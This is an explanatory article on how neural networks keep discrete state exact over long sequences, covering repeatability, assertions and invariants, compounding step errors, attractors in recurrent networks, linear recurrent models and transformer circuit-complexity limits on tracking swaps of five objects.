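# Symbolic Consistency and Repeatability over Long Horizons in Neural Networks

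## Exact state, repeatable runs and how software is checked

Symbolic consistency means keeping discrete facts exactly right at every step of a long sequence, such as which piece stands on which square, who holds which ticket, or how much money an account contains. Conventional software does this routinely. Neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, often lose such facts as the sequence grows, and the same network may return different results on two runs with the same input.

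Suppose a ledger opens at zero and a thousand entries follow, each a payment in or out. After each entry, the system needs to keep only the current balance, because that and the remaining entries are enough to work out every later balance. Computer scientists call the facts a system must carry from one step to the next its *state*, and updating them as events arrive *state tracking*. If the system misreads entry 412 by ten dollars, every balance from then on will be ten dollars off, even if it handles the remaining 588 entries correctly.

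### Being right, repeating and agreeing

Someone who relies on the ledger wants the balance to be right after every entry. They probably also want repeatability, meaning that the same file gives the same closing balance when it is run again. The balance should also stay the same when the file is reworded without changing its meaning, for example by spelling out the amounts in words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, write this last condition as f(x) = f(T(x)), where x is the input, f is the system and T is any change that preserves meaning.

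A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. The Vancouver Stock Exchange once had a share index that was repeatable but badly wrong. According to a newspaper report retold in *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (Floyd, 1985), the exchange calculated the index to four decimal places and then cut off the last digit instead of rounding it, as often as 3,000 times a day. Each cut lost about 0.00045 points on average. After 22 months the index stood 574 points below the 1,098.892 it should have shown. The calculation involved no randomness, so the same trades fed through the same program would have produced the same wrong figure. The program could also give different results for equivalent inputs. A rise of 0.0014 posted in one go could add 0.001 to the index, while the same rise posted as two steps of 0.0007 could add nothing.

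The other combinations are easy to build. Imagine a program that puts every ledger into one standard form and then adds a random amount, drawn afresh each morning. It treats all rewordings alike, and it is wrong by a different sum each day. Or a system may carry the balance exactly through one run of one file, then slip on the rerun, or on the same file in other words. (A system that was right on every run of every ledger would of course repeat itself and agree across rewordings, at least where there is a single right answer. What people can observe is a limited number of correct runs, and those guarantee neither.)

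A language model can give the same answer each time it sees a question and still give a different answer when the question is reworded, and this effect is large enough to measure. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from four benchmarks, checked that the meaning had survived, and put them to 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with random word choice switched off. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% on a set of factual questions, both for the original wording and for the majority answer across rewordings. Yet the grade changed on 23% of those questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. Larger models were steadier, with GPT-4.1 changing grade on 3% to 5% of the mathematics problems.

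Once a model takes actions, "the same output" needs a precise definition. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) compared repeated runs of models that investigate data errors by calling software tools. One configuration reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Khatchadourian also points out that "a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement." Matching outputs can also hide a difference in state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and found four cases in which the printed output and the verdict matched but the stored data did not.

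### How a network produces its output

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The resulting list is the input to the next layer, which has its own weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes an instruction to add the entry to the balance. If the network does add them, it is because training produced weights that have that effect.

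A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the usual design, all positions pass in parallel through a fixed number of layers, which mix in information from earlier positions. A recurrent network reads step by step instead and carries a vector forward as its memory. Either way the last layer yields a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

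p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, and raising it spreads the probability more widely across tokens. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Greedy decoding, the limit as T goes to zero, always takes the most probable token, which removes deliberate randomness and in principle makes the output a fixed function of the input. In practice, the output of hosted services still varies a little because of how their hardware orders arithmetic, although *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replays from a local model that served one request at a time with a fixed seed. Some of the instability that Faghih and colleagues measured in hosted models could therefore be run-to-run noise.

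If the model has written "balance: 1,340", later steps can read the balance from the text. Otherwise, a transformer has to compute the balance from the entries within its fixed number of layers. Reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer, help because they add sequential computation and record partial results in the text.

The number exists only as a pattern of real values between one written token and the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent whole numbers along a helix, a curve that goes round as it advances. To add two numbers, the models combine their positions on the curve, much like adding hours on a clock face, and the result raises the score of the matching answer token. A vector slightly off the position for 1,340 is still a valid vector, but it is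 nearer to some other number.

Ordinary computer memory also relies on a continuous quantity, voltage, but its circuits keep pushing each voltage back to one of two levels, so small disturbances don't add up. Choosing a token does something similar for a language model. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, which removes small errors in the scores as long as the right digit still ranks first. Otherwise, a wrong digit enters the text as definitely as the right one would have.

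### Tests, assertions and proofs

People usually check a program by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with an answer worked out beforehand. For example, entries of +50, −20 and +5 should leave a balance of 35. This assumes that the tester can put the program into a known starting state, with nothing relevant hidden, and that a program that passes once will pass again when the test is repeated. The tester only has to specify the right answer for that one input.

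Programmers often take deliberate steps to make runs repeatable. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes how Amazon's cloud engineers run a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls thread scheduling, timing and message arrival order, so that they can specify an ordering that once caused a bug. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), notes that the US aviation regulator requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. The code that checks software must be repeatable too. *AgentRewind* (2026), which tests recovery from mistakes in long tasks, includes an audit of its 82 grading programs. The audit found that none uses random numbers to reach a verdict or accesses the network, and that identical final states get identical verdicts.

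Testers often don't know the correct output for a given input. Property-based testing avoids this problem by generating many inputs and checking a general property of the results. Metamorphic testing, which *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, shuffling the ledger entries must leave the closing balance unchanged, and appending a payment of 10 must raise it by 10. The choice of relations to test matters a good deal, because a program that always prints zero passes the shuffling test.

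Testing cannot cover every case. There are roughly 10^2,299 possible ledgers with a thousand entries, where each entry is a whole number from −99 to 99.

Alan Turing suggested a different approach in a talk at a Cambridge conference in June 1949, which *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces. He compared checking a program to checking the sum of five four-digit numbers. A checker given only the total, 26,104, must redo the whole addition at one sitting because of the carries. If the total of each column is also given (34, 17, 29 and 23, from the right), the checker can verify the columns separately and then do one small addition. Turing said programmers should help the checker in the same way, by stating at chosen points in the program what must be true of the machine's state. The checker can verify these statements, called assertions, in any order.

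A program can also check assertions as it runs, such as that the balance equals all payments in minus all payments out. Amazon's engineers do this on a larger scale by comparing logs from live systems with a formal specification. This method checks each run as it happens, so runs need not be repeatable, but it requires access to the state and a specification that covers every case the program may encounter.

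Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned assertions into a system of proof. The central rule concerns loops. Suppose an assertion is true before the first pass, and every pass that starts with it true also ends with it true. Then it is true after any number of passes. This is mathematical induction, and an assertion of this sort is an invariant. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Set r to x and q to 0; as long as r is at least y, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. The invariant is

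x = r + y × q

The equation x = r + y × q holds at the start, because x = x + y × 0. Each pass preserves it, because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q. When the loop stops, r is less than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and each pair satisfies the equation.

The ledger's invariant is that the balance after t entries equals the sum of the first t entries. A short proof that each new entry preserves this equality covers a ledger of any length. Such a proof would have failed for the Vancouver index, because a single truncation breaks the equality, but a test of one update with a tolerance of 0.001 would have passed.

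Proof assumes more than testing does, because it requires a complete account of the state and of what each instruction does to it, including what happens when a number is too large for its memory cell. If the machine wraps round to zero, the ledger proof holds only while the balance fits. Repeatability then comes from the instructions having defined effects, and if a step is random, the proof has to cover every outcome. The specification must be exact, but even an exact one may leave out something the user cares about. Hoare's theorem covers only what is true if the program stops, so it still holds when y = 0 and the division loop runs forever. Turing had already asked for a separate argument that the program stops, based on a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine halts.

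These methods could in principle work on a neural network, since its weights are fixed numbers and each multiplication has a defined effect. But the assertion is hard to write. Hoare's q and r are named quantities with a known meaning, while a position on a helix, spread over thousands of coordinates, isn't labelled as the balance.

### How small errors compound

Without a proof that every step is right, one can still measure how often a step is right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, do so on a task very like the ledger, a running sum, and set out the basic arithmetic. Step accuracy, p, is the probability that one update is correct. If the steps are independent and no error is ever repaired, the probability of t correct steps in a row is p^t. Setting p^t equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the number of steps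 the system completes at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999 it is about 693.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success | Chance of a perfect 1,000-entry ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 | 90% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lengthens the horizon about tenfold, so a gain that looks trivial on a one-step test can determine whether a long task is feasible. The horizon depends just as much on the required success rate. A system with a horizon of 693 steps at a 50% success rate has a horizon of only 10 steps at 99%, which an accountant might consider the bare minimum.

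The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of being correct and that the system never corrects itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, finds that real success curves run both above and below the formula's predictions. Sinha and colleagues themselves saw step accuracy fall as their task went on, which lowers the success rate. Self-correction can raise it, since a system that re-adds the column every fifty entries can catch an error before it reaches the closing balance.

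The independence assumption is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a program handles 99% of ledgers perfectly but gets every step wrong on the remaining 1% because a bug makes it misread one currency. Its average step accuracy is 0.99, the same as in the first row of the table, but its chance of a perfect thousand-entry ledger is 99%.

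## A two-state memory in a recurrent network: why a continuous state drifts

Parity is about the smallest task that needs a recurrent network's memory vector. The network reads a string of zeros and ones and, after each symbol, reports whether the count of ones so far is even or odd. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct answers are odd, odd, even, odd.

Parity is a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states (here even and odd) and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. A 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. The ledger is also a finite automaton if its balance has a floor and a ceiling. A conventional program stores the current state as an exact symbol. A recurrent network has only real numbers, so each state has to be a region of values. For example, any positive x could mean even and any negative x odd. The automaton's table doesn't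 distinguish between values in the same region, but the network's next value depends on the exact value of x. Small errors can therefore build up unnoticed until x crosses into the wrong region.

### Errors that never fade

Take a network whose memory is a single number x, starting at +1. On a 1 it multiplies x by −1, and on a 0 it keeps x as it is. With exact arithmetic this tracks parity for ever. Now add a random error to each step, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.01. Multiplying by −1 reverses an error without shrinking it, so every error the network has ever made is still in x at full size. Independent errors partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps t:

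spread = 0.01 × √t

After 10,000 steps the spread is 1, which equals the distance from +1 to the boundary at zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, x is on the wrong side of the boundary about 16% of the time, up from 2% at 2,500 steps.

Errors that always point the same way do damage much sooner. Suppose a network counts modulo 5, so that the count returns to 0 after 4. It can place the five states on a circle, 72 degrees apart, and turn by 72 degrees whenever it reads a 1. Suppose also that training has left it with a constant error of 0.001 radian (about 0.06 of a degree) at each step. Whoever reads the memory picks the nearest of the five points, and picks the wrong one as soon as the accumulated error exceeds half the gap between neighbours, which is π/5 or 0.628 radian:

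0.628 / 0.001 = 628 steps

For the next 1,257 steps every answer is off by one, and after that by two. Random errors of the same size would take about 395,000 steps to spread to half the gap. This network would pass any test on strings of 500 symbols. On a longer string it would fail at the same place on every run, so repeating the test would give no new information.

### Attractors and level restoration

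A different update rule removes the problem. Let the network replace x by tanh(2x) at each step, where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Starting from 0.5, x goes to 0.76, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.956, and settles near 0.96. Any other positive start leads to the same place, and any negative start leads to −0.96. Mathematicians call such points attractors. (Zero is a fixed point as well, but an unstable one, because x moves away from it at the slightest push.)

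The slope of the function at a fixed point determines whether a small error there grows or shrinks. At 0.96 the slope is 2(1 − x²), or about 0.17, so each step shrinks an error to about a sixth of its size. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.0017 and then 0.0003. If a new random error of 0.01 is added at every step, the spread levels off at 0.0101, whereas the linear memory's spread reached 1 after 10,000 steps. To track parity, the network applies tanh(2x) on a 0 and tanh(−2x) on a 1. The second rule moves x from near one attractor to near the other and shrinks errors just as strongly.

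This memory has an invariant of the kind Hoare used for his division loop. If x is at least 0.441, then tanh(2x) is at least 0.707, so any error smaller than 0.266 leaves the next value above 0.441 again. The same holds for negative values with the signs reversed. By induction, the network gets parity right on strings of any length, as long as no single error reaches 0.266. Bell-curve noise has no maximum size, so a large enough error, or a run of smaller ones in the same direction, will eventually flip the memory, although at a typical size of 0.01 this would take an extremely long time.

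Logic gates have a response curve of the same shape. A gate's output changes steeply with its input in the middle of the range and hardly at all near the two ends, so every gate pushes the voltage back toward one of two levels. Engineers call this level restoration.

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, worked out what happens without restoration. He considered a one-bit memory that misfires with probability ε in each cycle, independently of everything else. If the bit starts out right, the chance that it is right after s cycles is

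1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^s / 2

With ε at 0.01, that chance falls to 57% after 100 cycles, close to the 50% of a coin toss. Von Neumann's remedy was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires and pass the bundle through components that output the majority of three inputs. The Towers of Hanoi case also uses voting to correct errors. If a fraction α of the wires is wrong and the errors are randomly spread, one pass through perfect components leaves a fraction 3α² − 2α³ wrong. Starting from 20%, successive passes leave 10%, 3% and 0.3%. Like tanh(2x), this function has two attractors, here at 0 and 1, with an unstable point between them, here at one half.

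Real majority components also fail, so the result holds only if their failures are independent and, even in the most favourable arrangement, each component fails less than one time in six. Von Neumann's first general construction needed a failure rate below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of components for each extra layer of the circuit. He judged this growth impractical and used large bundles instead. Gács (1986), working on the same problem, concluded that stored information decays and that a machine must actively maintain it.

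### Giving a network discrete states

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to form attractors, because a slowly drifting memory can give right answers on all the training strings. In the early 1990s, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth examined networks that had learned small automata in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, and found that the memory vectors formed clusters, roughly one for each state. As the test strings got longer, the clusters became unstable, and the network, in their word, "forgets" where the clusters are.

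Zeng and colleagues rounded the memory to discrete values before feeding it back into the next step. Rounding removes any error smaller than half the distance between allowed values, so these small errors don't accumulate into drift. It also makes training harder, because training follows slopes and a rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. They therefore used the slope of a smooth function as a stand-in during training. The resulting networks learned as well as earlier ones and stayed stable on strings of any length, although a stable network that has learned a wrong entry in the automaton's table will keep applying it. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, did the rounding with an adaptive clustering procedure, which lets the discrete states form during training.

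The weights can also be calculated instead of trained. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a simple procedure can turn any finite automaton into a recurrent network that classifies strings of arbitrary length correctly. The network uses smooth S-shaped units and no rounding. It needs "second-order" connections, where weights multiply products of memory values and inputs, as in the parity rule above, where the input decides between 2 and −2. The weights must also be large enough. For a single unit that feeds back to itself through the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, centred on one half, two attractors appear only if the weight exceeds 4, because the slope in the middle is a quarter of the weight. In a larger network, each unit also receives small outputs from units that should be off, and the total can grow with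 the number of units.

In a companion paper on large automata, Omlin and Giles derived a worst-case bound in which the required weight strength grows with the size of the automaton. They then built networks for random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states and found that almost the same strength was enough for all of them, though specially chosen automata needed stronger weights as they grew. The construction requires the full transition table in advance, so it shows that stable networks exist but not that training will find one.

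In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) asked what a network needs to run an automaton reliably despite noise. Its space of memory values must contain separate regions with some room inside them, and each update must carry every point of one region into the region for the correct next state. The stretch above 0.441 in the tanh example is such a region. Casey also argued that a network with finitely many noisy memory values can do no more than a finite automaton. The published proof had a gap, which Casey repaired in *Correction to Proof* (1998).

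Maass and Orponen (1996; full version 1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved a similar limit for a wide class of analogue machines, including networks of spiking neurons. Any amount of analogue noise reduces them to at most the power of finite automata. Without noise, a single real number could in principle hold an unlimited count in its endless digits. Noise wipes out distinctions finer than its own size, so a bounded range can hold only finitely many distinguishable values. The theorem assumes that noise affects the stored values at every step and that answers must beat chance by a fixed margin. Many networks fall short of this upper limit, including the linear memory with its error of 0.01, which eventually loses track even of parity.

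### How trained networks hold up

*Learning Stable Update Rules* (2026) tests whether a network's failures depend on the stability of the process it imitates. A small network repeats the same learned update for a preset number of steps. One task is to compute the logarithm of a factorial by adding the logarithms of 1, 2, 3 and so on, a process that does not shrink earlier errors. After the network was trained on sums of up to 30 terms, its relative error grew roughly linearly on sums of up to 150 terms. When the correct term was supplied at each step and the learned part was limited to a small correction, the error stayed below 0.83% over the same range.

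The second task, Fibonacci numbers, is in between. The ratio of successive numbers approaches a fixed value, which acts as an attractor, but a small error in the growth rate still compounds. The third is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, which repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with the smaller one and a remainder. The paper classes it as contracting because the numbers keep shrinking. A network trained on numbers up to 50 had a median error of about 6% on numbers up to 300 when the calculation took no more steps than those in training. With more steps it failed, even on moderately sized numbers.

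Euclid's method also contracts, but unlike the tanh memory, it shrinks the numbers without pulling a wrong number back to the right one. It arrives at 6 from 48 and 18, but at 1 from 48 and 17. An average error of a few per cent may be acceptable for an estimate, but a divisor that is 6% off is wrong. A separate attractor for each state keeps a discrete fact exact, and a process can settle down without having such attractors.

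In *The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026), He and Wu tested discrete states directly by training an LSTM, a common recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps, to track the order of five objects as they were rearranged. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so the task is an automaton with 120 states. They trained the network on 10,000 strings of up to 40 moves and counted a test string as correct only if the network gave the right order after every move. The LSTM was correct on 99.9% of strings of length 40 and 85.8% of strings of length 1,000.

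An LSTM can evidently carry an exact state far beyond its training length, but it makes more errors per move on the longer strings. Failing on 0.1% of 40-move strings means roughly one error in 40,000 moves. At that rate, the networks should have got about 97.5% of the long strings right. They got 85.8%, which corresponds to about one error in 6,500 moves. Drift would explain the difference, but so might one poor network among the five that He and Wu trained, since four perfect networks and one that got 29% of the long strings right would also average 85.8%.

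He and Wu's own system was exact at every length. From the training strings it recorded which combinations of current order, move and next order never occur, then settled on a sequence containing none of them. In effect it recovered the automaton's table and kept the states discrete throughout. This was easier because the training data gave the correct order after every move.

### Linear recurrent models

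The LSTM and the tanh network share a practical drawback, which is that they are slow to train. Each step needs the finished result of the one before, so hardware cannot process the positions of a long text side by side. Many newer recurrent models therefore leave out the S-shaped function between steps. They update the memory vector h by

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + b_t

where the matrix A_t and the vector b_t depend on the current input. (The strict term for this is affine, because of the added b_t, but most people call these models linear.) Two such steps in a row amount to one step of the same form, with matrix A₂A₁ and added vector A₂b₁ + b₂. A computer can thus combine steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and cover 1,024 steps in ten rounds, with about as many again to fill in the intermediate results. Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*,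 show that a long list of recent designs fits this pattern, including Mamba and DeltaNet.

Early linear RNNs could not represent parity. Mamba, for example, multiplies each memory value by a factor between 0 and 1, which cannot change the value's sign. Grazzi, Siems, Zela and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that at finite precision these models fail on parity whenever all the eigenvalues of the state-transition matrix are positive. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line, and parity needs an eigenvalue of −1. Allowing negative eigenvalues was enough to fix the problem. The sign must also depend on the input, because a 1 must flip the memory and a 0 must not. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) shows that a single layer must have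 both negative eigenvalues and input dependence.

Counting modulo 3 requires a matrix that can rotate the state. Multiplying two reflections gives a rotation. DeltaProduct, an extension of DeltaNet, applies several reflection-like matrices per input symbol. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear model with enough of these matrices can represent any finite automaton.

Restricting the matrix reduces computation but limits what the network can track. A diagonal matrix, for example, scales each memory value separately. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at finite precision, a single layer of this kind cannot track any group of reversible moves in which order matters. Adding layers helps with some of these groups, but never with the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Stacked layers also often failed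 to learn tasks they could in principle represent. Unrestricted matrices do not have this limit, but *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) points out that they require prohibitive amounts of computation and memory, so designers look for structured matrices in between.

A recurrent network that can represent the automaton can still drift. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that a linear model which preserves its states exactly cannot correct errors between them. In the one-number memory, suppose a sequence of inputs should leave parity unchanged. Its combined effect x → ax + b must then return +1 to +1 and −1 to −1, so a + b = 1 and −a + b = −1, which gives a = 1 and b = 0. An error of 0.01 at the start is therefore still 0.01 at the end. The tanh rule can correct such errors because its slope is shallow at both attractors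 and steep between them.

The theorem doesn't give the number of steps before a model fails. For steady drift, Chung and colleagues estimate it as half the distance between neighbouring states divided by the drift per step, the same calculation that gave 628 steps above. They trained 13 kinds of recurrent network on strings of up to 60 symbols, tested them on strings of up to 1,000, and recorded the greatest length at which accuracy was still at least 90%. Some of their results are below, each for the better of the one-layer and two-layer versions.

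| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (linear, positive factors) | 60 | 60 | did not learn |
| Negative Mamba (linear, signed factors) | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (linear, products of matrices) | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Token-gated network (linear, dense matrix) | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh network (non-linear) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

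These figures overstate every model's performance, since they come from the best of several training runs and 90% is a lenient threshold for exactness. The parity column further overstates the performance of the linear models, because a 1 reverses the sign of an accumulated error. On a string of ones, a constant bias therefore cancels every second step. This makes parity a poor test of error correction, although researchers use it widely.

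To test correction more directly, Chung and colleagues disturbed the memory at step 20. In the tanh network, the disturbance shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in the Mamba models, but only because their whole memory fades, which brings the states closer together as it shrinks the errors. Not every non-linear function is enough. Networks that rescaled the whole vector to a fixed length after each step failed on the three-object task. In the modulo-5 example, such rescaling would keep the memory on the circle but would not correct its angle.

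Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, got much better results from a linear model by deleting the added term b_t, so that the input could act only by choosing reflections. On the task of following one of five objects, networks trained with the term on strings of length 32 were perfect at that length but no better than guessing at position 512. Without the term, median accuracy at position 512 was 100%. Networks trained with the term had often learned a working automaton too, since setting the term to zero after training restored accurate tracking in 18 of 20 runs across parity and three permutation tasks, among networks given just enough reflections. Howe also started some networks at a hand-built exact solution with the term at zero. Training made the term grow, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 23%.

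Networks trained to count modulo 3 drifted even without the added term. With four reflections per step, their median accuracy at position 512 was 0%, far below the one third expected from guessing. This suggests that a steady rotation had carried the memory into a neighbouring state, as in the modulo-5 example. Howe leaves open why networks learned exact solutions to the permutation tasks but not to this simpler one.

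Howe's success at 512 steps is compatible with the theorem. Reflections leave an error the same size, so the networks must have learned their reflections precisely enough that little error arose. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers to about one part in ten million. If rounding were the only source of error, and every error were in the same direction, the modulo-5 counter would last about six million steps. That would be enough for most purposes, but training has to get the angle right to seven digits. A tanh memory works with far less precise weights, but it has to be trained step by step. Chung and colleagues suggest alternating linear layers with non-linear ones, or finding ways to train non-linear networks in parallel.

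## Following five objects through a thousand swaps

A transformer has no memory vector to update step by step, so it doesn't drift in the same way as a recurrent network. It can use the whole input each time it produces an output, but it has only a fixed number of layers to work out the current state, however many events the input contains.

Researchers often test this with five objects that change places. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eva start in rooms 1 to 5, and a document lists three swaps:

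| Event | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cara swap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cara and Dev swap | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The same swaps in reverse order leave Ann in room 4, Ben in 1, Cara in 2 and Dev in 3. All four end up in different rooms than they did with the original order, so a tally of who swapped with whom is not enough to find the answer.

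The 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, together with the rule for doing one after another, form the group S5. Although seven bits can store the current arrangement, one misread swap makes every later arrangement wrong, as with the ledger, unless another mistake happens to cancel it. The error lasts because every swap is reversible, so two different arrangements are still different after the same swap.

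### Ten rounds instead of a thousand steps

A computer can combine a thousand swaps in ten rounds instead of applying them one at a time. In each round it combines adjacent pairs, as it does with the steps of a linear recurrent model, and the last round leaves a single rearrangement that gives everyone's final room. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, but a transformer that carried out one round per layer would still run out of layers on a long enough list.

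Layers can do more than combine pairs, though. An operation called attention lets each position take a weighted average over all earlier positions at once. This handles most of the computation for parity, because a network can count all the ones and then check whether the total is odd. Computer scientists use the theory of circuits to find out whether a similar method could exist for five objects.

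A circuit is a set of simple gates wired together without loops, and each input length has its own circuit. The depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class NC1 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose gates each take at most two signals and whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Such circuits can combine swaps in pairs. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits with one fixed depth for all input lengths, using gates that can take any number of signals and output the majority value. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 also contains everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute, provided the number of digits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input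 length.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that following five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His proof represents logical operations as rearrangements. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara start in rooms 1, 2 and 3. One yes-or-no fact decides whether Ann and Ben swap, and another decides whether Ben and Cara swap. The possible swaps, in order, are Ann–Ben, Ben–Cara, Ann–Ben and Ben–Cara, and each happens only if its fact is true. If neither fact is true, nobody moves. If only one is true, the same swap happens twice and cancels out. If both are true, Ann ends up in room 3, Ben in room 1 and Cara in room 2. The four swaps therefore compute an AND, because people end up in different rooms exactly when both facts are true.

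With five objects, one can choose the moves so that the result of one AND serves as an input to the next, to any level of nesting. With four or fewer, the nested moves eventually cancel out. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a formula nested log₂ n levels deep becomes a list of about n² moves.

A fixed-depth transformer that followed five objects correctly at every length could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it by 18 November 2026, when *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) still relied on it as a conjecture. Anthropic released a machine-checked proof a few days later, which *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains, but it separates two other classes, which are made up of polynomials.

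### Errors on short lists

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't explain any particular error. In its usual form it implies failure at infinitely many lengths, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) needs a stronger assumption to show failure at every length beyond some point. Neither version gives the length at which failure begins. Under the conjecture, the number of layers has to grow, but only with the logarithm of the list's length. Ten rounds are enough for a thousand swaps, and even a small language model such as Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers. The theory may well allow a model of ordinary size to follow a thousand swaps in a single pass.

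Actual models fail much sooner. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, a list of two rearrangements and asked for the result with no visible reasoning. It was right 3 times out of 100, and it usually copied the latest rearrangement as if that were the new state. Two rearrangements need to be combined only once, so a shortage of layers can't be the reason. Presumably the model never learned in training to do this in one pass.

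Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) report a small experiment in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* where depth was a more likely cause of failure. They trained a two-layer transformer on lists of up to 16 moves. It solved lists of up to 6 moves but did no better than guessing on lists of 12 or more, even after eight times as much training. A network of the same depth that passed its output at each position to the next solved lists of every length up to 16.

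### Solutions that stop at the training length

A transformer that learns to track a state in one pass usually finds a shortcut, meaning a computation with far fewer sequential steps than there are events. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for tasks such as parity, and for tracking up to four objects, where the nested moves cancel. They also found that the shortcuts learned in training tend to work at the training lengths and fail beyond them. For example, a network that has learned to label totals of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39 as odd could be perfect on strings of 40 symbols but have no rule for a total of 41.

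Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of failure in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* when they trained an eight-layer transformer on parity with strings of 3 to 40 bits. On 256-bit strings, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

Developers could train a network on every length they expect it to meet. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much data that would take. In more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which a network could learn to add numbers modulo m, testing only on lengths that also occurred in training. As the length and the number of states increased, the amount of data needed grew much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks. When the training data gave only the final answer, transformers failed on all but the smallest versions of the task.

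Ebrahimi and colleagues traced much of this to the transformers not sharing what they learned between lengths. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so training on examples of length 10 also helps it with length 20. The transformers gained almost nothing from examples of other lengths and sometimes did worse with them, so they seem to have learned a separate solution for each length.

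The form of the training data mattered even more. To learn sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, a transformer needed about 2 million examples if it had to report the running total as it read each number. If it could read the whole input first and then write the totals one after another, it needed about 1,700.

### Writing each arrangement down

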